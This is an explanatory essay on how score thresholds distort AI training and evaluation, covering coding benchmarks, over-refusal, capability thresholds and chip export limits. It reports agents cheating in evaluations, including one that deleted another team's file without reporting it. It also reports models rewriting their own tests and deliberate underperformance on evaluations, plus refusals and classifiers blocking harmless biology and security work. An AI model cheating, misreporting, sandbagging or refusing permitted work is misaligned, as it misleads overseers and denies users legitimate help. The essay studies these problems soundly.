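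With thresholds 10% lower, quality levelled off too early, and with thresholds 10% higher, training pushed the scores past the point where they were useful. A third variant, which maximised the scores subject to caps, did worse than the other two. Moskovitz and colleagues blame this on unstable training, so a well-placed cap isn't enough by itself.

The variant with minimum scores closely resembles the cutter's problem, since the developer tries to reach a score while preserving the original model. But here the developer wants the score to stop at the threshold, because raising it further would make the replies worse.

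Moskovitz and colleagues, however, needed some access to the measure of true quality to find the turning points, and they used automatic measures instead of human judges. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later tested the approach with a language model as the scorer, but still used a more trusted "gold" model to find where to stop.

### When stopping at the threshold helps

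Training under a safety limit pushes the safety cost up because behavior with a higher cost earns more reward, while training on a proxy pushes the score up because the score is the reward. A threshold stops either increase at a chosen point, which is good if going further would do more harm than good.

Suppose each unit of cost in the worked example does a fixed amount of real harm, measured in the same units as reward. The table shows reward minus harm.

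| Harm per unit of cost | Best possible cost | Net value there | Net value with a limit of 25 | Net value with no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 160 | 137.5 | 150 |
| 5 | 25 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 0 |
| 8 | 10 | 10 | −12.5 | −150 |

The limit of 25 is exactly right when a unit of cost does 5 units of harm, which equals the multiplier at that limit. If the harm is 8, the limit is too loose but still far better than none. If the harm is 2, having no limit would be better. A developer can therefore check after training whether one more unit of cost would do as much harm as the multiplier implies. The same kind of condition holds at a proxy point, where a slightly higher score brings no further gain in quality.

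Ray and colleagues argue that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, below which reducing the cost further doesn't make a system meaningfully safer. If so, using the whole allowance does no harm. But they also write that equal total costs typically mean equal risk, when explaining how to measure safety during training. On that view, a robot that takes 25 unsafe steps is more dangerous than one that takes five, but training doesn't favor the second if both are within the limit.

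### Harms that the cost leaves out

The Lagrangian has no term for a harm that the cost function doesn't count. A tighter limit may reduce that harm or increase it, depending on whether avoiding the counted harms makes the uncounted one easier or harder to avoid.

| Route | Reward | Counted cost | Vases broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the hazards | 10 | 40 | 0 |
| Past the vases | 9 | 20 | 5 |
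| The long way round | 4 | 5 | 0 |

With no limit, the robot goes through the hazards and breaks no vases. With a limit of 25, the best policy takes that route a quarter of the time and otherwise goes past the vases, so it breaks 3.75 vases on average. With a limit of 5, it takes the long way round and breaks none.

In Safety Gym's easier goal-reaching tasks, the robot can hit one vase without penalty. Researchers could train robots under several safety limits and count these collisions to see whether a tighter limit makes them more or less frequent.

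An average can also hide how the harm is distributed. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, warn that a limit on expected cost treats rare, severe events the same as frequent, mild ones, which can lead to riskier behaviour. A robot meets an average limit of 25 unsafe steps per attempt if it takes 25 in every attempt, or if it takes 250 in one attempt out of ten and none in the others.

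For language models, the cost function is a model that makes mistakes. Dai and colleagues' labellers looked for 14 categories of harm in single exchanges, so their labels don't cover harm that builds up over a long conversation. The final cost model misclassified about 14% of test answers when sorting them into safe and harmful. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still used that model to measure harm in its safety experiments.

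Ray and colleagues respond to this kind of objection by arguing that developers can learn cost functions from people and reuse them across tasks. For example, a rule against hitting humans applies whatever a robot is building. This should reduce the number of harms that developers leave out. But if a cost model wrongly scores a helpful, harmful answer as harmless, that answer earns its full reward without using any of the allowance, so training under the limit will favour it over a similar answer that the model correctly scores as harmful.

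## Code that passes its tests and is still rejected

The maintainers of a software project read proposed changes as well as testing them, and may reject one that works but would be hard to maintain. In March 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared maintainers' decisions with the automatic pass mark of SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 SWE-bench problems.

### Four maintainers and 296 changes

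METR recruited two maintainers from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation tool) and one from pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 changes that AI models had written for 95 of the benchmark's problems. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. The main comparison uses the 265 passing changes and assumes that maintainers would have rejected every change that failed.

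The five models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which date from mid-2024 to late 2025. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each change. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, which made the AI-written changes easier to accept.

Reviewers can be inconsistent, so METR had the same maintainers review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68%. METR therefore counts a 68% acceptance rate as a score of 100%, and a model scores 50% if the maintainers accept 34% of its changes.

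On this adjusted scale, the maintainers' scores averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automatic ones. Without the adjustment, the difference was 34.9 points. These figures imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of problems, while maintainers would have accepted their work on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

The adjustment depends on only 47 human changes. With a sample that small, the true acceptance rate for such changes could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, and METR's margin of error does not include this uncertainty. The gap would be about 16 points at 55% and about 30 at 81%, so it is real, but its size is uncertain. Maintainers may also have recognised some of the human changes, which would make the gap look larger than it is.

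### Reasons for rejection

Maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting a change that had passed its tests: it didn't properly fix the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for instance because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions.

Poor code quality is the only reason for rejection that is clearly something the tests don't measure. If a change passes without fixing the problem, the tests have mismeasured what they are supposed to measure, like a scale that shows 1.00 carat for a 0.95-carat stone. The 24 points include both kinds of failure.

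The mix of faults varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 51 problems, compared with 30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found that more of its passing changes didn't do what the problem required. Claude Opus 4 passed on 60, and much of its progress was from failing code to working code with quality faults. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly in quality. GPT-5 wrote substantially lower-quality code than the Claude models.

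METR does not conclude that the models can't write acceptable code. Each model had a single attempt and couldn't revise it after feedback, whereas human developers usually do. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they normally have, and the study covers only one benchmark and one way of running the models.

### Is quality rising more slowly?

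A gap at one date can't show that quality fell, or that it would have been higher without the pass mark. We can use METR's data to compare rates of improvement, but the evidence is weak.

| Data included | How much faster automatic scores rose, in points per year | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All five models | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| Without GPT-5 | 4.1 | 12.1 |
| scikit-learn only | −12.1 | 10.0 |
| Sphinx only | 21.4 | 7.6 |
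| pytest only | 23.7 | 10.5 |

Removing one model more than halves the difference, and for scikit-learn the maintainers' scores rose faster than the automatic ones. METR therefore treats the slower rise in maintainers' scores as only suggestive.

The blog Entropic Thoughts went further and concluded that language models had not improved at programming for over a year, because a constant acceptance rate predicted METR's data slightly better than a rising one. Five models are too few to support that conclusion, since a flat line can easily predict so few points better than a sloping one by chance.

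Even a well-established difference would be hard to interpret, because a maintainer's decision is a pass mark too. Suppose each change has a single quality score, and the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. Changes that score above 50 pass the tests, and maintainers accept those above 65.

| Average quality | Pass the tests | Accepted by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 7% |
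| 55 | 69% | 16% |
| 65 | 93% | 50% |
| 70 | 98% | 69% |

When average quality rises from 50 to 55, the pass rate gains 19 points and the acceptance rate only 9. When it rises from 65 to 70, the pass rate gains about 4 points and the acceptance rate 19. This example has only one quality, so no other quality is being neglected. Acceptance rises more slowly at first because maintainers require higher quality than the tests do.

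METR also asked the maintainers how close each change was to being acceptable, from 0 to 100%. It then counted the changes rated above 80%, and again found a gap and a slower rise. But 80% is another threshold, so the average rating over time would be more informative.

### Newer models

METR does not appear to have repeated the study with newer models. The closest substitute is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain that maintainers write the grading criteria for tasks from their own projects. Some criteria are "blockers", meaning the maintainers would refuse a change that failed them. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score depends on how many criteria it meets and how important they are.

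In one task, a model had to create a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line of each multi-line warning through the new function and printed the remaining lines directly. Users would see the same text, but if somebody later changed where the function sends its warnings, only the first line would go to the new place. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the code received no credit even though it worked perfectly.

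In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 34.3% on the benchmark's 100 hardest tasks. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 54.6% on version 1.1. The revision makes the comparison inexact. However, Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes one of its rules, which gives zero to models that look up solutions online and should lower scores if anything. This progress is hard to reconcile with the idea that models have stopped getting better at writing acceptable code.

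Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has larger tasks and 43% more blockers, and scores on it are lower.

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

These scores don't show whether METR's gap has narrowed. The tasks are different, and programs and AI graders, rather than the maintainers themselves, judge each change by the maintainers' criteria.

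The table does contain one before-and-after comparison. Cognition made SWE-2 by giving Kimi K3 further reinforcement learning. *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports that this raised its FrontierCode 1.1 score by 5.8 points. Its score on Terminal-Bench 4, where automatic checks decide whether a task is complete, also rose by 5.8 points, from 21.5% to 27.3%. The training therefore improved test results without visibly reducing acceptability. However, Cognition built both the model and FrontierCode. When FrontierCode changed, SWE-2 dropped from third to sixth among the eight models Cognition compared. Some of the gain may have been specific to the older version, although SWE-2 still led Kimi K3 by about six points.

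### Tests that fail sound work

Automatic tests can also be too strict. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), experienced engineers examined 138 of the benchmark's problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that the problem didn't specify. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the description didn't mention.

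One set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the problem. If a program did the job with a differently named function, the tests failed when they tried to load "get_annotation". That error stopped the whole test file from running, so giving credit for the share of tests passed would not have helped much. Another problem described one fault, but its tests covered three. In that case, scoring by the share of tests passed could have given a model some credit for fixing the fault described.

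Models can pass unreasonable tests if they have seen the answers. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that were almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one case, the model's written reasoning included an option from the software's later release notes, and the hidden tests required that option. If newer models have memorized more of the benchmark, their automatic scores could rise faster than maintainers' ratings even if nobody is neglecting quality.

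OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its 731 tasks are broken too. Some tests were too strict, but others covered so little of the requested feature that incomplete work could pass. Human reviewers named weak coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks. The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks, so they must have passed broken ones amounting to at least about a tenth of the benchmark.

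Overly strict tests could also affect METR's result, since METR assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. It checked this assumption on the 31 failing changes, which covered 27 problems, and found only one problem where the tests had rejected valid work. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's much higher figure, because OpenAI picked problems that a strong model kept failing and asked whether the tests could reject a sound solution, not whether they had rejected a particular one.

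But METR didn't choose the 31 changes at random. If maintainers would have accepted a fifth of all failing changes, the adjusted gap would shrink from 24 points to about 12. A fifth would be surprisingly high, since they accepted only about two fifths of the changes that passed.

### Cheating and honest poor work

Passing the tests with bad code is different from cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts a model as cheating if it exceeds a task's permitted scope or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. Claude Opus 4.8's awkward warnings meet neither definition. They resemble a thick girdle on a diamond, which is a poor way to reach one carat but adds real weight. A model that rewrites its own tests is more like the cutters who added tiny facets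 so that GIA would record too small a depth.

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It measures how often AI agents cheat in 25 scenarios. Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) describes one in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion. Tampering with the scoring program also counts as cheating.

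The table gives the rates for eight of the 20 models. Those for the Claude models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from a news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
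| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

All these models faced the same scenarios, so a target alone doesn't determine how often a model cheats. The tracker can't show whether the models would cheat less under a graded score, because it doesn't vary the scoring rule.

Cheating also seems unlikely to explain most of the unacceptable code from the better models. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in about 4% of Gray Swan's runs but missed more than half of the points on FrontierCode 2.0. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but it suggests that most of the lost points came from honest work that wasn't good enough.

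### Isolating the effect of the pass mark

SWE-bench hides its tests from the model, so an agent can't tell when its code passes and stop there. If the benchmark's pass mark lowers quality, it must do so before the agent starts work, through training or through developers' choice of which version of a model to keep.

An experiment could test the effect on that choice. A developer would take many versions of one model and select some by the share of problems on which every test passes, and others by the average share of tests passed. Maintainers would review code from both groups without knowing which group it came from. If the first group wrote worse code but fixed the problems equally well, the threshold would be the likely cause. A third group, selected partly on maintainers' ratings, would show how much quality the developer loses by leaving those ratings out of the score.

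The maintainers would need to review failing changes as well as passing ones, since the selection rule affects which changes pass. They should also rate quality on a scale, which would require fewer reviews than accept-or-reject decisions. With accept-or-reject decisions and an acceptance rate near 40%, reliably detecting a difference of five percentage points would take roughly 1,500 reviews per group, compared with the 296 AI-written changes in METR's whole study. Giving every group the same problems would also reduce the number of reviews needed.

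## Safety evaluations with pass marks

AI developers test their models for safety as well as skill, and they don't always want a high score. They want a model to refuse nearly every harmful request, so refusal tests resemble the one-carat mark, which cutters try to reach from below. But if a model turns out to be very good at cyberattacks, they may have to delay its release and pay for stronger safeguards. Tests of dangerous ability therefore resemble Pakistan's tax notches, where people gained by staying under the line.

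### Refusing the right requests

A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a test made up only of harmful requests. Such a test does not measure whether the model still answers harmless questions on sensitive subjects. Developers call refusing those questions over-refusal.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, gives rates for both harmful and harmless requests in the same 16 policy areas and seven languages. Anthropic tested each model on its own and in the company's consumer app, where the model also receives standing safety instructions.

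| Model | Harmful requests answered harmlessly: model alone | In the app | Harmless requests refused: model alone | In the app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

For all four models, the instructions made harmful answers rarer and over-refusals more common, as expected if the two qualities compete. But the trade-off was worse for some models than for others. In the app, Sonnet 5 refused more than four times as many harmless requests as Fable 5.1 and still gave slightly more harmful answers. Better training can apparently improve both qualities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on both over the company's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

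Even an over-refusal rate of 0.34% can mean many unnecessary refusals, because harmless requests probably far outnumber harmful ones. Suppose people send Fable 5.1 a million requests on sensitive subjects and 1% of them are harmful. At the rates in the table, the standing instructions would prevent about 490 harmful answers and cause about 3,400 unnecessary refusals, or seven for each harmful answer prevented. Whether that is worthwhile depends on whether the harmful answers would have helped somebody hurt people or would mostly have repeated what is in any library.

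Strict grading can also encourage a developer to make a model worse. On its own, Fable 5.1 had the lowest harmless rate of the four models, mainly because of questions about illegal drugs. In one case it declined to name a dose for an injection but explained how to make injecting safer. Anthropic grades this test conservatively and marked many such answers as failures because of their practical detail, even when they discouraged drug use. A developer who cared only about the score could train the model to leave out the safety advice, and some drug users might come to more harm.

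### The filters around the model

Anthropic measured the rates in the table without its classifiers, separate programs that check conversations with the public and block risky ones. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says the company tuned these safeguards conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly". It adds that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, but that on average they triggered in less than 5% of sessions.

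Some users were refused far more often than that average suggests. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the testing company Vals AI was refused on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 refused about 35%. Without its classifiers, the same model had refused 0.01% of the harmless requests in Anthropic's own test. The questions were different, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the classifiers evidently affected biologists and security engineers most, and the over-refusal rate did not cover them.

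This is the closest documented parallel to a cutter who accepts a worse cut to reach one carat. Anthropic knowingly gave up some of a model's usefulness so that it could release the model at a level of risk it considered safe. The loss shrank within two months, when Anthropic announced in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) a change that cut the number of biology requests passed to the older model by about 85% in its tests. If the protection stayed equally strong, most of those diversions had resulted from releasing the model early and were not necessary for safety.

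For Fable 5.1, Anthropic again chose what it calls a wider safety margin against cyberattacks, accepting that its classifiers would block some harmless work. These classifiers still raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's classifiers did at launch.

### Answers between yes and no

In 2025, OpenAI tried to make the choice between answering and refusing less binary. Developers had traditionally trained models either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on what the user seemed to intend. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) argues that this approach works especially badly for dual-use questions, because the same information can serve a legitimate or harmful purpose. OpenAI's summary of the work, *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, gives the example of a user who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display, and who might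 be planning a celebration or building explosives.

Safe completion, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, focuses on whether the answer is safe rather than on what the user seems to intend. The model learns to be as helpful as it can within safety constraints, which is similar to the aim of training under a safety limit. It can then give general information and leave out dangerous details.

An invented example shows the benefit. Suppose 5% of the people who ask a certain question mean harm. A full answer is worth 1 unit when given to an honest user and does 30 units of damage when given to a user who means harm. For a general answer, the figures are 0.6 and 1.

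| Response | Calculation | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 30 | −0.55 |
| Refusal | | 0 |
| General answer | 0.95 × 0.6 − 0.05 × 1 | 0.52 |

If the model can only answer fully or refuse, it should refuse, and 95 honest users out of 100 get nothing.

OpenAI reports that safe completion improved both safety and helpfulness compared with refusal training, especially on dual-use subjects. But the company removed the all-or-nothing choice and changed what the training rewarded at the same time, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from removing a threshold. Tests can also reintroduce the threshold. For example, Anthropic's new test of influence operations, such as running networks of fake citizens online, counts partial help towards a harmful result as a failure even if the model doesn't finish the task.

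### What it costs to cross a capability threshold

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has committed to stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two such levels, High and Critical. OpenAI won't release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a goal.

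Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at this level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability and was pausing any work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release. The company's largest planned training run was also on hold. Monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covered. The large run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first announcement.

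The threshold explains only part of this. The two-week pause came shortly after another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI says it applied the strictest security to all work involving Astra, and monitored the model whenever it used tools, specifically because Astra might have Critical ability.

The restrictions also made Astra less useful to some users. OpenAI at first gave only a small group of testers access to it for advanced cybersecurity work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged its limits would prevent some users from fixing security flaws for legitimate purposes. The monitors may even stop long tasks with no obvious connection to security. A threshold for dangerous ability can therefore also lead to over-refusal.

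Anthropic made a similar promise. The 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed a release if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, or if the company had put stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, in place. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development if it could not have adequate safeguards ready before the next level. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It judged that the model fell short of the next level, at which a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons.

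Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* raises safeguards in smaller steps. Google DeepMind (2025) reserves its most rigorous safeguards for "critical capability levels", but in April 2026 it added "tracked" levels. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these trigger an assessment and proportionate safeguards when a risk is significant but not yet critical.

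Smaller steps should reduce the cost of bunching. In the invented diamond example, cutters gave up an average of $220 each to collect a $500 premium. With two $250 premiums at well-separated weights, cutters would move only stones within three hundredths of a carat of each weight, at an average cost of about $93. Slightly more stones would move in total, but cutters would no longer make the largest sacrifices.

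### How a developer could stay below

Unlike a diamond cutter, who can't change the scale or the definition of a carat, an AI developer often builds the model, chooses the test, runs it and writes the threshold. The developer therefore has several ways to end up on the side of the threshold that costs it less.

A test reveals only the ability that testers manage to draw out. They can draw out more by giving the model better tools and more time, or by using a version without safety training. A company that would rather not find a dangerous ability could stop looking sooner. An earlier comparison, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, found that only seven developers' policies dealt with drawing out a model's abilities, while 12 dealt with accountability. Models can also hold back. According to OpenAI's summary of its system card, Astra could deliberately underperform in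 evaluations without detection in adversarial tests.

How testers count refusals can decide a result. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions about weapons correctly, gets 25 wrong and refuses 35. It scores 40% if refusals count as failures, 62% if testers leave them out, and 75% if they count as successes. If the threshold is 50%, the model falls below it only when refusals count as failures. *GPT-6 Astra*, a review of the system card, quotes OpenAI's explanation that it counts refusals as successes to get a conservative upper limit on ability.

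Training produces many snapshots of a model, and a company could test one that happens to look safer. Anthropic says it tested the final snapshots unless it notes otherwise, and it identifies the configuration used in each test. The configuration can greatly affect the result. For example, Fable 5.1 failed on 5.3% of harmful requests by itself but on 0.5% in the app.

When a model's score varies from run to run, testing it again can raise the chance of at least one favourable result. If that chance is 20% on a single run, it is 67% over five independent runs (1 − 0.8⁵) and 89% over ten. If the runs have much in common, such as the same questions, the chance over five runs is between 20% and 67%.

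Repeating a test raises the chance of a favourable result only if the developer can pick the best run. If the scores follow a bell curve and the developer must use the average of five runs, the chance falls from 20% for a single run to about 3%. Anthropic runs one of its attack-resistance tests eight times per model to narrow the margin of error.

No public evidence shows a developer repeating a test of dangerous ability until the model scored below a threshold. But Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) documented repeated testing in an ordinary competition between models. They found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta privately tested 27 versions on a popular ranking site before it released Llama 4. Meta wanted a high score and a developer in a safety test would want a low one, but choosing the most favorable of many results skews the score in both cases.

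Companies have changed their thresholds and the safeguards that go with them. Anthropic's list of amendments shows that in March 2025 it split its threshold for automated AI research into two levels and added a threshold for weapons development. An amendment in May 2025, the month Anthropic first released a model under ASL-3, excluded more kinds of insider from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand. The 2026 policy puts less emphasis on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, a summary of an earlier Anthropic system card.

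AI News' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In August 2026 the company was rewriting its framework because models were reaching levels it had mostly imagined in 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

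These amendments show that companies can change a threshold, but not that they did so to avoid crossing it. OpenAI was tightening its safeguards during the rewrite. It had also acted on Astra before it was sure that the model was Critical, which a company trying to stay below the threshold would be unlikely to do. Companies may even benefit from crossing a threshold, because declaring that a model has dangerous skills also advertises its ability.

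A developer can also keep the threshold but discount the result. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for current models and used simulated people instead of real ones. Those are good reasons, but they would apply equally to a low score. A company could keep such judgments fair by writing down before the test what would make its result invalid.

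### A speed of 1.97 and a threshold of 2

One dispute is about how much AI speeds up AI research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold in Anthropic's July 2026 policy. A model crosses it if capabilities improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause of the increase.

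In its public risk report, dated August 2026, Anthropic described the speed-up as significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic expressed more doubt in a private version. Its best estimate there was slightly under two, and it suspected that the true figure was lower, but it also thought it plausible that the overall speed-up was already more than double. METR, which saw the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

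METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models in July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. By early November, Anthropic had told investors that it might "imminently meet" the condition for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, thought Anthropic had already met it. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) objected when Anthropic did not declare the threshold crossed for its next model.

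A single estimate of 1.97 under a threshold of 2 is not evidence of bunching, though it may look suspicious, and the gap is tiny compared with the uncertainty. Mowshowitz gives METR's estimate as approximately 1.9, potentially up to 3. The result also depends on how analysts convert researchers' productivity into progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that speeding up labour fourfold would make progress only 1.75 times as fast. With a slightly different conversion, the same evidence could give an estimate above 2.

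The pass mark does the most harm here by limiting what readers learn. "Not yet by a factor of 2" could mean 1.2 or 1.97, though 1.97 is a much stronger reason to prepare. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

### Too few models to count

There are too few of the most advanced AI models for economists to test for bunching the way they have with tax returns in Pakistan and cars in Japan. Only a few companies build these models, and each releases a handful a year.

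Suppose 30 models scored near a threshold and chance alone spread them over ten equal groups, averaging three per group. Any particular group would contain six or more models about 7% of the time, and at least one of the ten would do so more than half the time. Finding twice the expected number of models just below the threshold would therefore be weak evidence, whereas the same excess was overwhelming evidence in the Japanese car data.

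The models also lack a common scale. Whether a model can replace a rare expert is a matter of judgment, each company defines its own levels, and the tests change from one model to the next. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic hasn't made clear what higher number would have triggered its next biological threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, similarly found the framework's High threshold for cybersecurity vague. Without a numerical threshold, an economist can't tell which models are just below it.

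Some AI laws set thresholds on a common scale, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's law on frontier AI covers models trained with more than 10²⁶. A developer could stay just under a threshold by ending training slightly early.

Even so, few models would end up near a threshold by chance. If the computing power used to train a company's largest model grows fourfold each year, it goes from 10% below the threshold to 10% above it in less than eight weeks. Companies often don't publish how much computing power they used, and an outsider's estimate may easily be wrong by more than 10%.

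Training compute is also only a rough proxy for danger. A developer with better data or methods could stay below the threshold and still build a model as dangerous as others above it. European regulators can therefore designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and a company with a model above it can argue that its model isn't one.

### Chips made for the export rules

AI chips are a much clearer case of a product designed to fit a threshold. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports to China of powerful AI chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 reached exactly 600, so the company made a version for China, the A800, that reached 400.

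A year later, the government dropped that criterion and set limits on processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it handles. It also considered a chip's performance relative to its area. The relevant limit for a chip like the H20, Nvidia's next product for China, was 2,400, and the H20 scored 2,368.

There are even fewer chips than models, so the evidence here comes from a change in the threshold rather than a count. Chip designs changed when the threshold moved, similar to the response to Pakistan's turnover tax.

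The limits on processing left out memory speed, which often matters more than computing power for running a finished model. The H20 could read its memory at about 4 terabytes a second, compared with 3.35 for the H100, a far more powerful chip that Nvidia could not sell to China. The rule therefore restricted China's ability to run advanced models less than you would expect from the processing scores. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 would also need a licence, and this time it referred to memory speed, but it let sales resume within months.

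### Margins, outsiders and undisclosed tests

Developers can leave a margin by acting before a model reaches the threshold. OpenAI did so when it strengthened safeguards because it couldn't rule out Critical ability. Suppose a model is dangerous at a score of 50 and the test has a typical error of 5 points. If the developer acts only on scores of 50 or more, it will miss a model whose true level is 50 half the time. If it acts on scores of 42 or more, it will miss that model about 5% of the time. But a model whose true level is 40 will trigger the safeguards about a third of the time, and its users may then face needless refusals.

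This protects against honest errors but does less to change incentives, because the costs now begin at 42 and a company that wanted to avoid them would aim for 41.

Outside evaluators have less reason to want a particular result. METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the threshold after seeing non-public documents. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR kept the right to disclose the existence of redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. Readers therefore know how far to trust METR's conclusion as an independent judgment, but they can't check the reasoning.

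Evaluators can also keep their tests secret. In *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision*, Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) studied an employer who wants an agent to work on two tasks when only the agent knows which is easier. An agent who knows how much each task will pay can concentrate on the easier one. If the employer conceals which task will pay more, an agent who dislikes risk will hedge by working on both. Because the agent then bears more risk, the employer must pay more for the same total effort. Opacity is most likely to be worth this cost when the employer needs both tasks done and the agent only slightly prefers one to the other.

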